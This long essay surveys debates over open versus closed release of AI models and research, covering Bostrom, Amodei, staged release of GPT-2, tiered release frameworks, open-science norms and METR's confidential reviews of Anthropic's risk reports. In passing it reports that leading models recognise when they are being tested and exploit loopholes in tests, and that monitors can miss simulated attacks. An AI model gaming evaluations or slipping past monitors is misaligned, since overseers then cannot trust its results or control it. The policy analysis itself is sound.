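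The principle would also have discouraged many people who were right. *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that acting without general consent has usually been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues discussed Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. They suggested that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. They also accepted that in societies too deferential to authority, the curse may have done some good by countering that deference.

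A developer that wrongly withholds something can still publish it later, but that does not help people who would have benefited in the meantime. If the withheld work is a defence, the delay can also be dangerous.

### Amodei's statement of July 2026

On 27 July 2026, Anthropic published Dario Amodei's reply to the open-weights letter, in which he applied much of this reasoning to current AI. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because the people he worried about were unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

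His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. He thought it was irrelevant to that danger whether the weights were open. The worst case might be a model trained in secret for an army and a security service, and keeping weights closed offers no protection against that.

His second fear was that people would use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves would have serious alignment problems. Openness mattered here because, he wrote, developers find it very hard to apply safeguards to open-weight models or monitor their use. He doubted that broad access favours defenders, and gave biology as an example. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

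That example is a good reason to doubt that access always helps defenders. It does not show that access usually helps attackers, and Amodei did not say that it did. He wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory testing, which he hoped would settle the matter. But a test can show only how much a model would help an attacker, not how fast a country could make and distribute a vaccine.

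Anthropic has a large commercial interest in the answer. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model behind the dispute, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 in blind tests of one kind of coding. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) notes that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and that by August the company reportedly had annualized revenue of $65 billion and was preparing to go public. Amodei conceded that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal.

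David Sacks has long accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which a business shapes regulation to hold back its rivals. In October 2025 he called its approach "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, argued more narrowly that Anthropic opposed a ban on open-weight models while trying to stop the practices that make them good, and that distillation is a form of learning, not theft. He added that Anthropic had never released an open-weight model and had itself paid a large settlement over pirated books.

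Anthropic's warnings have not always helped its business. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using the company's newest models, and critics accused Anthropic of helping to cause the ban by talking so much about danger, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). Joy and Bostrom also made the underlying argument before Anthropic existed.

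Amodei answered the charge of regulatory capture in August, writing that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones, often by exempting firms with low revenue or less capable models. Kahn found the general case for regulation persuasive. He noted that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, though he granted that big chains probably comply more easily. The exemptions would spare a university or a start-up with a less capable model. An exemption based on capability would not help a developer that gives away a model as capable as Anthropic's, and that developer may have much less revenue to pay for the tests.

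## The case for deciding by component and by stage

Some researchers think developers should decide separately whether to release each part of a technology, rather than make the whole technology open or closed, and that these decisions can change as the technology and the defences against it develop. For example, a developer could publish a safety method this year, release a model's weights next year and never publish a recipe for a pathogen.

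### Bostrom's answer for each component

Bostrom's urn of inventions supports restriction, but he reached a more mixed verdict on AI in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He treated openness as having several dimensions, each a matter of degree, and considered the effects of increasing each one.

In the near term he favoured almost all of it. Copying software costs next to nothing, so free code lets more people use existing techniques. He was less sure about the medium term, because a company that cannot keep its ideas secret may spend less on research.

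He considered two long-term problems. The control problem is how to make very advanced AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem is how to get whoever controls it to use it for the common good. His conclusions differ by component.

| Component | Long-term conclusion | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety techniques | Publish | Outsiders can improve them and correct the developer's optimism |
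| Goals, values and governance | Generally publish | Rivals who expect to share the gains have less reason to cut corners |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Society can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
| Science and source code | Risky near the arrival of very advanced AI | Close competition leaves the leader no time to pause for safety work |
| Data | Much like code | Privacy adds a difficulty, and many datasets suit only one application |

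Bostrom called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it does not reveal too much else. He thought outside criticism should help safety work most, because developers get less objective feedback on safety than on capability and so can more easily fool themselves about it.

Science and code published long before the critical period would probably have spread by then anyway, so a project might start open and close later. But Bostrom noted that a developer that keeps the right to close cannot credibly promise to share advanced AI, and that promise is one of the main reasons to want openness.

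The answer also depends on how much weight future generations get. Almost 1 per cent of the world's population dies each year, so if advanced AI could greatly extend lives, even a short delay would mean that many people now living die before they can benefit. Giving priority to those people is a reason to favour openness, which probably speeds progress and spreads the gains. If future people count equally, avoiding extinction and other permanent losses matters far more than avoiding a few years' delay. On that view, Bostrom tentatively judged that the closer race created by openness would do more harm than good.

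He did not list trained weights as a separate component, but the current dispute is mostly about them. Like code, weights help competitors catch up. They also give people a finished tool, so his case for publishing code early does not automatically extend to them.

### Bringing defences forward

Bostrom's advice to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones is called differential technological development. Anders Sandberg credits Bostrom with the idea in *Differential Technology Development*, and starts from the conjecture that if research continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability that is possible. If that is right, bans can only delay dangerous technologies, but people can still change the order in which technologies arrive. Sandberg points out that vaccines could have come before long sea voyages, which would have prevented massive epidemics in the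 Americas.

Protective technologies can make another technology less harmful, as carbon capture does for a power plant. They can also defend against it or replace it with something safer. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, add that in practice someone has to foresee what a technology will do, and someone has to be able to change when it arrives. They think both are sometimes possible.

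Applied to publication, the principle suggests releasing what helps defenders and holding back what helps attackers until a defence exists. Similarly, the followers of Mo Zi in ancient China taught defensive warfare to cities under attack. But a program that finds software flaws is harder to classify because both attackers and defenders can run it, and its developer can choose only who gets it first.

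Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls his version of the idea defensive accelerationism, or d/acc. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) expands the name to "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants faster progress in technologies that protect people, and he wants those technologies to spread power so that no small elite decides for everyone what is right. His examples include open-source vaccines and cleaner indoor air. These are easy cases for openness because publication helps almost everyone and gives an attacker little.

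For AI, he also wants to make users, deployers and developers liable for harm and to set up a global "soft pause" on industrial-scale hardware, according to the news site Coinlive. Someone would have to decide when to use the pause, so even d/acc would still have gatekeepers.

### GPT-2 and structured access

OpenAI tried deciding by stage in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so in February it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released a 355-million version in May, a 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. Meanwhile it watched online forums for signs of misuse and gave four outside institutions early access to study bias, misuse and ways to detect text the model had written.

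Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, reported minimal evidence that GPT-2 had been misused. The people they saw discussing misuse mostly lacked the skill to do much harm, though the team admitted that it could easily miss a government or a sophisticated criminal group. These findings do not show that staged release worked, because GPT-2 may not have been much use to criminals, and nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February.

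OpenAI did not fully control the timing either. A student in Munich replicated the model and decided not to publish it, but a group at Brown University published a similar one in August. Solaiman and colleagues had been largely unable to find out how far such efforts had got, because laboratories keep unpublished work private. They also had to negotiate a separate legal agreement with each partner, and every extra partner made a leak more likely. Solaiman has recounted that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and that the weights leaked 12 days later.

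Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, does not count the release of GPT-2 as structured access, because anyone who downloaded a version could use it however they liked. He distinguishes between a model as information, which people can copy, and a model as a tool, which a developer can lend. Withholding some of the information rarely separates good uses from bad ones. For example, Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT produced offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but users who found a replacement online could run it in full.

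Lending the tool gives the developer more options. With GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, OpenAI allowed tasks such as extracting keywords, banned spam and judged some other uses case by case. It could block people who broke the rules and change the rules later. Shevlane adds that developers must stop users from altering or copying the model, for example by limiting queries, which makes it harder to train a copy on the model's outputs. Outside researchers could still study the model's inner workings by sending the developer an analysis program to run, much as British researchers analyse patient records under "code only access".

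### Two schemes for release

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose making openness proportional to demonstrated safety. Most models could still be open. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it, under rules like those of the UK Biobank, which holds medical data. Others could experiment with it in a "sandbox", a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these tiers. Public AI safety institutes would lead the work on tests and thresholds.

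The verified downloads are the weakest part of the scheme because they give researchers the actual weights. One careless or dishonest researcher could make the weights public, and nobody could then recall them. Sandboxes are safer for the most dangerous models.

The three also explain why they want a common standard. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI deliberately trained a copy to perform malicious tasks, and concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

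The framework that Tse and colleagues published in 2026 goes into more detail. It comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open-weight models and so has an interest in workable rules. They judge a model on four dimensions:

- *deployment environment*, meaning where people will run the model and who can oversee them;
- *threat source*, meaning who or what could cause harm, including attackers, human error and the model itself;
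- *enabling capability*, meaning the abilities that a particular harm depends on;
- *societal resilience*, meaning how well a society can withstand the harm and recover.

A model crosses a threshold when the first three together exceed what the fourth can absorb. Assessors make one overall judgement rather than applying a formula. They then place the model in a green zone (full release), a yellow zone (restricted or staged release) or a red zone (no release until a new assessment). The Shanghai AI Laboratory had already used such zones in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), and rated every model it assessed green or yellow.

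The rules are stricter for open weights in two ways. Assessors can judge a hosted model as the company will run it, with its filters and monitoring, but they must judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced team could make it do with further training. The rules also take effect at a lower level of capability for open-weight models, because nobody can monitor their users or cut off their access.

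Tse and colleagues leave out the risk that AI escapes human control because they see no substantial evidence that open release increases it. Their framework therefore doesn't cover Bostrom's main long-term worry about openness.

### One model through the framework

Suppose a company has trained a model that is good at programming and laboratory biology, and wants to publish the weights. Assessors choose ten difficult steps in producing a dangerous virus and count how many the model could help a trained biologist complete. It helps with three when its safeguards are on, and with six after a specialist team removes them and trains it further (these numbers are invented).

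The assessors also consider who could use the model and how well society could cope. If the weights were released, anyone could run the model offline, where the company could not monitor it. Ordinary users could not retrain such a large model, but a professional team could strip out the safeguards and post the result for everyone. A vaccine would take years, and some suppliers of made-to-order DNA do not check what customers are buying. They decide that a hosted model enters the yellow zone if it helps with more than seven steps, and an open-weight model if it helps with more than five. This model is therefore green as a hosted service and yellow as a download. Its programming skills might be rated green in both forms if software companies can fix flaws quickly.

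Next they look at what is already public. If the best existing open model helps with four steps, the release adds two. If a rival has already published a model that helps with six, the release adds almost nothing. Tse and colleagues would count its marginal risk as minimal, though they want developers to review the combined risk of such releases periodically.

In the yellow zone, the company could release its model in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Z.AI let vetted security partners test the model first, then widened access and offered it through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Our imaginary company could also wait. If DNA suppliers began checking every order, the assessors might raise the open-weight limit to six, and the company could then publish the same model's weights.

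A different team of assessors might have chosen six from the start. Tse and colleagues leave the gap between the two limits to judgement, although in this case the gap determines whether the public gets the weights.

### Testing open and closed models alike

Many companies test their models voluntarily, but Amodei wants testing before release to be mandatory for both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues fear a "two-tier system" in Europe that examines closed models rigorously and lets equally capable open-weight models through with minimal oversight.

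Treating the two alike could mean giving them the same tests and the same pass mark, or holding them to the same level of risk, in which case an open-weight model needs a stricter pass mark, as in the example. The first rule doesn't account for the fact that open weights can't be recalled once released. Under the second, because the risks do differ, a regulator will sometimes let one company sell access to a model but forbid another to give away a similar one. Critics who already suspect Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture would probably object.

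Tse and colleagues want developers to test again after any important change to a model's training, tools or mode of release. A company that hosts a model would have to repeat the relevant tests before publishing the weights. Once the weights are public, other people can change the model without telling anyone, so testers have to anticipate before release what those people might do. Pre-release testing also doesn't address Amodei's first fear, a model that a government builds in secret and never releases.

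### Are the tests good enough?

All of these schemes depend on tests that may not work well. Tse and colleagues warn that leading models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and exploit loopholes in the tests. They also want assessors to try modifying a model, because questioning it shows only the minimum that an attacker could get out of it.

Experts also disagree about what to measure. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biological weapons, one by the US National Academies and one by the research organisation RAND. Both found that AI could not yet create a biological threat without substantial human expertise. But the National Academies looked mainly at specialised design tools, while RAND looked at general language models and was much more alarmed. A regulator could reasonably have set different tiers depending on which report it read.

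Developers publish assessments of their own models, but Concordia AI writes in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* that these assessments are not standardised or independently verified.

Nobody can recall weights once they are published, so poor tests are a reason to leave a wider safety margin before publishing the weights of the strongest models. Poor tests are a weaker reason to abandon tiers, because someone still has to judge which models are dangerous unless a government allows all releases or forbids them all.

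### Who holds the gate?

Developers now decide what to release, and their safety practices vary a great deal. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI (American), DeepSeek (Chinese) and Mistral (French). The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so its standards are demanding, but developers also have a commercial interest in what they decide.

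An independent body might do better than developers at choosing who gets early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests a neutral "staged release board" for this purpose. Outside auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access over an unflattering report. The board would still have to choose fairly. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) raises the concern that structured access could entrench existing inequalities among researchers, and recommends standard procedures for granting it.

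Buterin's version of the argument raises the broader objection that any gatekeeper gains power over everyone else. Shevlane replies that open release gives each person the freedom to use the technology, but no say in how others use it. Wide availability also doesn't always help the weak. Anyone can buy handcuffs, but they mostly help the police, who have the legal right to use them. He would rather have governments or civil society bodies set the rules for access. That is a good answer where those bodies are accountable, but where they are not, an open model at least lets people work without their permission.

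A gatekeeper also has to be able to enforce its restrictions. Sandberg reviewed past attempts to ban or control technologies and found that none was completely effective. They tended to succeed when the technology needed large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people wanted it, or when one authority could decide and enforce. They tended to fail when people could make or copy the technology cheaply and out of sight, as the US government found when it tried to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s. Training a leading AI model takes expensive data centres that are hard to hide, but the finished weights are a file that can be copied, much like encryption software. A gatekeeper therefore has most of its influence before the weights are first released, and only over developers within its reach.

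## The case for open scientific methods

Openness of method means publishing hypotheses, protocols, evidence and failures so that others can check the work. It does not require openness of product, which means handing over the working artefact, such as a virus sample or a file of model weights. A company can keep a model's weights secret and still publish how it tested the model, what the tests found and which safeguards failed. Some people who accept limits on dangerous products therefore want the science behind them to stay open.

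AI developers often release a model's weights but publish little about their methods. For *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) read what the ten organisations with the most-downloaded open-weight models had each published about their most popular model of 2025. Six of the ten mentioned keeping harmful material out of the training data, two of them in no more than three sentences. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what happens when someone trains the safeguards away. None mentioned training a model to resist such tampering, releasing it in stages or tracing copies afterwards. The developers may have done more than they reported, but anyone can download these models without learning whether or how the developers tried to make them safe.

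The two kinds of openness overlap because, as Tse and colleagues point out, some research on how models work internally needs direct access to the weights.

### Merton and Polanyi

The American sociologist Robert Merton set out the classic argument for open science in a 1942 essay on the norms he thought scientists lived by. One, which he called "communism", was that discoveries belong to everyone, so the discoverer gets the credit but has no right to control who uses the result. Another was "organised scepticism", the habit of withholding judgement until the evidence is in and then examining it critically. The second norm depends on the first, because scientists cannot examine work they have not seen.

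Merton's example of a scientist who broke the rule was Henry Cavendish, who left many of his discoveries unpublished in the eighteenth century. His notes included the relation between voltage and current now known as Ohm's law, which Georg Ohm published decades later. Merton admired Cavendish's modesty but thought it misplaced in a scientist. His account implies that secrecy lets errors survive, because only the people who made them are able to find them.

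Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, was more concerned with coordination. In *The Republic of Science* (1962) he imagined a team trying to finish a huge jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. Giving each helper a few pieces to take away would achieve nothing, because few of them would fit together. A manager who told everyone what to do would slow the team to the manager's own pace. The best method would be to let everyone work on the puzzle in sight of the others, so that whenever someone fits a piece, the rest see what has become possible and adjust.

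If Polanyi is right, secrecy slows research even when nobody makes a mistake, because scientists repeat each other's failures and miss the steps that a colleague's result has just made possible. Research on filtering training data may be an example. Casper and colleagues cite two teams that found filtering could greatly reduce a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, and a third that found it ineffective when applied to gpt-oss. The details of the filtering probably matter, but precise comparisons are hard because developers often don't report how much data they removed.

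Scientists are less open than Merton's norms suggest. In the 1970s Ian Mitroff interviewed scientists who studied the Apollo moon rocks and found that they also valued some secrecy, partly because it kept others from stealing their ideas. Polanyi's argument also assumes that finishing the puzzle sooner is good, which may not be true for a technology that could do great harm before anyone has a defence.

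### What happened when people checked

Since 2012 several groups have repeated large numbers of published experiments. The best known, the Open Science Collaboration, repeated 100 psychology studies and reported the results in 2015. Ninety-seven per cent of the original studies had found a statistically significant effect, but only 36 per cent of the repeats did, and the effects in the repeats were on average about half as large. Colin Camerer and colleagues confirmed 11 of 18 laboratory experiments in economics (2016) and 13 of 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* (2018).

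Some of these failures may be due more to how the studies were repeated than to flaws in the originals. Critics of the psychology project objected that some of its teams had departed from the original procedures. The projects also did not compare open science with secret science, since every original study was public. They do show that publishing a result is not enough to get it checked, because many of these findings had stood for years before anyone repeated them.

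A cancer biology project showed how much the missing details matter. Timothy Errington and colleagues planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. They reported in 2021 that none of the papers described any experiment in enough detail to repeat it without asking the original scientists. For about a third of the experiments, those scientists gave no help or never replied. The team finished only 50 experiments, from 23 papers, and the median effect was 85 per cent smaller than in the originals.

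Secrecy also weakened one of the earliest warnings. In 2012 Glenn Begley and Lee Ellis reported that scientists at the drug company Amgen had confirmed only 6 of 53 landmark cancer studies. They did not name the 53, partly because Amgen had signed confidentiality agreements with some of the original labs. Other scientists therefore could not tell which findings to distrust or whether Amgen had repeated the work properly.

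Unpublished failures can be more dangerous than published errors. In 1980, British doctors gave the heart drug lorcainide to about half of 95 heart attack patients. Nine of the patients who took it died, compared with one in the placebo group. The doctors attributed the difference to chance, the company dropped the drug for commercial reasons, and nobody published the trial. In 1989, a much larger American trial found that two similar drugs, by then in wide use, were killing patients. When the British team published their trial in 1993, they wrote that the results might have given an early warning.

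### Writing the plan down first

Researchers can change their hypothesis or planned analysis after seeing the data. Preregistration addresses this by having them publish both before they start, so that readers can compare the plan with the paper.

Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true. If their experiments detect 80 per cent of the true effects and give false alarms for 5 per cent of the 900 false ideas, they will report 80 real effects and 45 false ones. Now suppose they try several analyses on each set of data and report whichever finds an effect, which raises the rate of false alarms to 20 per cent. They will report the same 80 real effects and 180 false ones, so more than two-thirds of their discoveries will be wrong. A reader who sees only the final papers cannot tell the two situations apart.

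Medicine has gone furthest with preregistration. The leading medical journals have required it for clinical trials since 2005, and the main American register lists more than half a million studies. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large trials funded by the US heart institute. Researchers began registering these trials in 2000. Of the 30 published before then, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published afterwards. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because other things changed in those years too, and improvements in ordinary care make it harder to show that a new treatment is better.

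Some psychology journals now accept papers based on the study plan, before anyone knows the results. Anne Scheel and colleagues (2021) found that 44 per cent of such papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96 per cent of ordinary ones. Researchers may save their riskier ideas for this format, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Most psychologists still don't preregister their studies. Tom Hardwicke and colleagues estimated that 3 per cent of psychology articles from 2014 to 2017 included a preregistered study, and 7 per cent of those from 2022.

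Preregistration is useful only if someone reads the preregistered plans. In 2023 a team that included leaders of the open science movement reported that findings produced with careful methods, including preregistration, nearly always replicated. Critics compared the paper with the team's public records and found that the team had not preregistered some of what it claimed to have preregistered. The journal retracted the paper the next year. The episode embarrassed the movement, but the critics could identify the problem only because the records were open.

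An AI company could do the same with a safety claim. Before testing a model, it could publish the test result that would lead it to delay the release. Outsiders could then see whether it changed that threshold after the results came in.

### The Corson report and NSDD-189

American policy on openness in research dates from a dispute in the early 1980s, when officials feared that the Soviet Union was taking military technology from open American science. In August 1982 the Defense Department had about 100 unclassified papers withdrawn from an engineering conference in San Diego. A month later a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, published *Scientific Communication and National Security*, usually known as the Corson report.

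The panel agreed that the Soviet Union was getting a lot of American technology but found that universities and open publication accounted for very little of it. Spying and purchases of equipment mattered far more. It recommended leaving most university research open and classifying the small part that needed secrecy. In between it saw a narrow grey area, where limited restrictions made sense only if all four of these conditions held:

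- the technology was developing fast, with a short path from basic science to use;
- it had direct military uses, or was dual-use and involved production techniques;
- the Soviet Union would gain a significant military benefit in the near term;
- the United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally good controls.

The techniques used to produce the strongest AI models would probably meet the first two conditions. The fourth is harder to meet because Chinese laboratories publish models that are only months behind the best American ones.

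President Reagan turned the panel's main recommendation into policy in 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Under the directive, the results of fundamental research stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and the government must classify federally funded results if it wants to control them. Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. The definition excludes proprietary research, industrial development, design and production, so it roughly matches the distinction between method and product.

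The directive still appears to be in force. Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, confirmed it in November 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, and in 2010 the Pentagon told its agencies to follow it. But it has always allowed exceptions where a statute provides for them, as export-control law does. An agency can also reserve the right to approve publications in a research contract, and work under such a contract no longer counts as fundamental research.

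NSDD-189 restrains the government but doesn't require anyone to publish. It also has little effect on the leading AI companies, which pay for their own research and treat much of it as proprietary. They decide how much evidence about their models the public sees.

### What the public version left out

Anthropic publishes reports arguing that its models pose little risk of catastrophe, and gives some outside reviewers a fuller version. One reviewer is METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the company's August 2026 argument about misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue aims its developer did not intend. The review is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

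Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But they based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on the safeguards and training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

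The withheld examples changed the reviewers' view of the monitoring but did not reverse their conclusion about the overall risk. Someone who read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much. This matters because the safety of more capable models will depend more heavily on monitoring.

METR found a simpler mistake in an earlier report. When Anthropic summarised a survey of some of its staff about how they used its models, it counted one missing response as a "no". METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence either way, partly because the sample was so small. Based on the report alone, the reviewers would probably have rejected its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. They accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

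### When the method is the hazard

In some fields, a description of the method is most of what an attacker needs. If a laboratory publishes a protocol for making a virus spread more easily, locking up the virus itself adds little protection, because a skilled reader could make another. Biologists have argued over several papers of this kind. In computer security, a working demonstration proves that a flaw exists, but attackers can also use it to exploit the flaw.

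How much a method gives away when it is shared therefore depends on how much it costs to turn the method into the product. Someone who learns exactly how a company trained its best model still needs an expensive data centre to copy it, whereas someone with a full recipe for a pathogen may need only a modest laboratory. But even a method that is expensive to carry out is useful to a well-funded rival. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it holds back some of its safety evidence because some of the information could help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

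A developer can often publish evidence about a model's safety without publishing instructions that would help an attacker. For example, it could report how many simulated attacks the model's monitors missed without explaining how to get past the monitors. This won't always work, because a reader who doubts the number may need to see the attacks.

The usual reply to the objection is confidential review, in which outsiders whom both sides trust see the dangerous details and publish only their conclusions. Reviewers can also ask questions, which readers of a published paper usually cannot do. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by the model Opus 4.6. It saw five passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

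Anthropic went further in October 2026, when it gave six METR staff nearly the same access as its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Under this arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require narrow redactions. It could have vetoed the October review, but it did not do so or redact anything.

### How far confidential review can go

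The next reviews, in November, showed both the value and the main weakness of this access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data. The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

The evidence is harder for outsiders to judge because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR's main finding was that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.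 METR could publish that estimate and a table of the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers cannot work out from these whether they would have reached the same number.

They have to trust METR instead, and some don't. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that the company could take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thought METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed accountants' independence rules.

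Bot Mutiny's summary of the November assessment gives some support to these complaints. METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the work for eleven weeks. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Until a law prevents it, an AI company can send assessors away for being critical, which a bank cannot do with its examiners.

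None of this shows that METR went easy on Anthropic. Its reviewers called the company's evidence inadequate in May and again in October, which reviewers beholden to the company would be unlikely to do. The complaints are a better reason to give the reviewers legal rights, and to have more than one group of them, than to ignore their findings.

Confidential review, even by a perfectly independent reviewer, satisfies only half of the case for open methods. It can catch errors, which was Merton's concern, but it doesn't let other researchers see the findings and adjust their own work, as people do in Polanyi's puzzle. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes a similar point about AI. Companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from what they publish, because legal and social obstacles make it very hard to share details privately. If one company finds that a monitoring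 method fails and tells only its reviewers, its competitors may keep relying on it.

Cotra, who helped to write a METR report on a break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face, wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Scientists outside the AI companies could then judge the risk for themselves. These scientists would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have less to gain from moving fast. They could also tell whether an evaluator is doing good work or is just friendly to the companies. Cotra accepts that full transparency is impossible. The Hugging Face report described METR's methods but omitted the prompts and code behind the analysis.

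Much of the remaining disagreement is about which redactions are justified. Anthropic described its November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That might be a safety reason, if faster rivals would leave everyone less time to prepare, but a company would also want to protect its lead. Outsiders cannot tell from the redacted text which reason applied. A reviewer who has seen the originals could publish how many redactions protect the public and how many protect the company.

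## Models of who gains from disclosure

Since 2002, researchers have built formal models of whether attackers or defenders gain more from a release, first for software and later for AI. None settles the question for every technology, but they help show which facts would change the answer.

### When openness helps both sides equally

Raymond argued that more examiners find more bugs, but some of those examiners are attackers. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Cambridge University computer scientist Ross Anderson proved that, under idealised assumptions, opening a system helps attackers and defenders equally. He based the proof on a standard model of how testing makes software more reliable.

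Suppose a bug makes a random test fail with a small probability ε. The chance that nobody has found it after *t* tests is e^(−εt). A large program has many bugs, with different values of ε. After long testing, the number left with a probability near ε is roughly K/ε, where K depends on the quality of the original code, so more of the rarely triggered bugs remain. Adding up ε × (K/ε) × e^(−εt) over all values of ε gives K/t, the chance that the next test will expose a flaw. Doubling the amount of testing therefore halves the failure rate.

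Now suppose the maker hides the source code, which makes every bug *d* times harder to find. This has two effects:

- The defenders' *t* tests are worth only t/d, so they leave more bugs behind. An attacker who could see the code would now succeed on a given attempt with probability K ÷ (t/d), or dK/t.
- The attacker can't see the code either, so each attempt is *d* times less likely to succeed. That brings the probability back to K/t.

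If hiding the code makes bugs five times harder to find, attackers face a program that is five times buggier, but each of their attempts is a fifth as effective, so the *d* cancels.

A company could try to combine the benefits of open and closed code by showing the code only to its own testers. Anderson thought this advantage would soon fade for a large commercial product, because tens of thousands of outsiders test early versions without the code. Even if seeing the code made each insider as effective as 100 outsiders, 50 insiders would do only as much as 5,000 outsiders. The advantage would last longer for a product with few outside testers.

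*Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, a later version of the paper, lists the theorem's assumptions. The program must have enough bugs for statistics to work, the bugs must be independent and follow the same distribution, testers must find them at random, and someone must fix each bug as soon as it is found. Anderson compared the theorem to the economic result that all well-behaved auctions raise the same amount of money under ideal conditions. In practice, some European governments raised huge sums from selling mobile phone spectrum and others raised very little, because of small differences in the auction rules. Auction designers can use the economic result to identify which conditions matter, and Anderson hoped his theorem would be useful in the same way for security.

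The assumption about immediate fixes fails most often. IBM used to fix a bug in its mainframe operating systems only when customers reported it for the eighth time. When Anderson wrote, most network attacks exploited flaws for which vendors had already released patches that users had not installed. If defenders are this slow, publishing a flaw helps attackers before it helps defenders.

Bugs are not always independent either. Banks protected cash machine PINs for about 20 years with special processors that few outsiders had studied. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many related flaws that secrecy had hidden, and the technology became largely ineffective.

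The quality of code and testing can also differ. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users as GNU/Linux, so by the simple formula it should have been 10 to 20 times more reliable. But each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year. Anderson inferred that GNU/Linux compensated for having fewer users with better initial code, more effective testing, or both.

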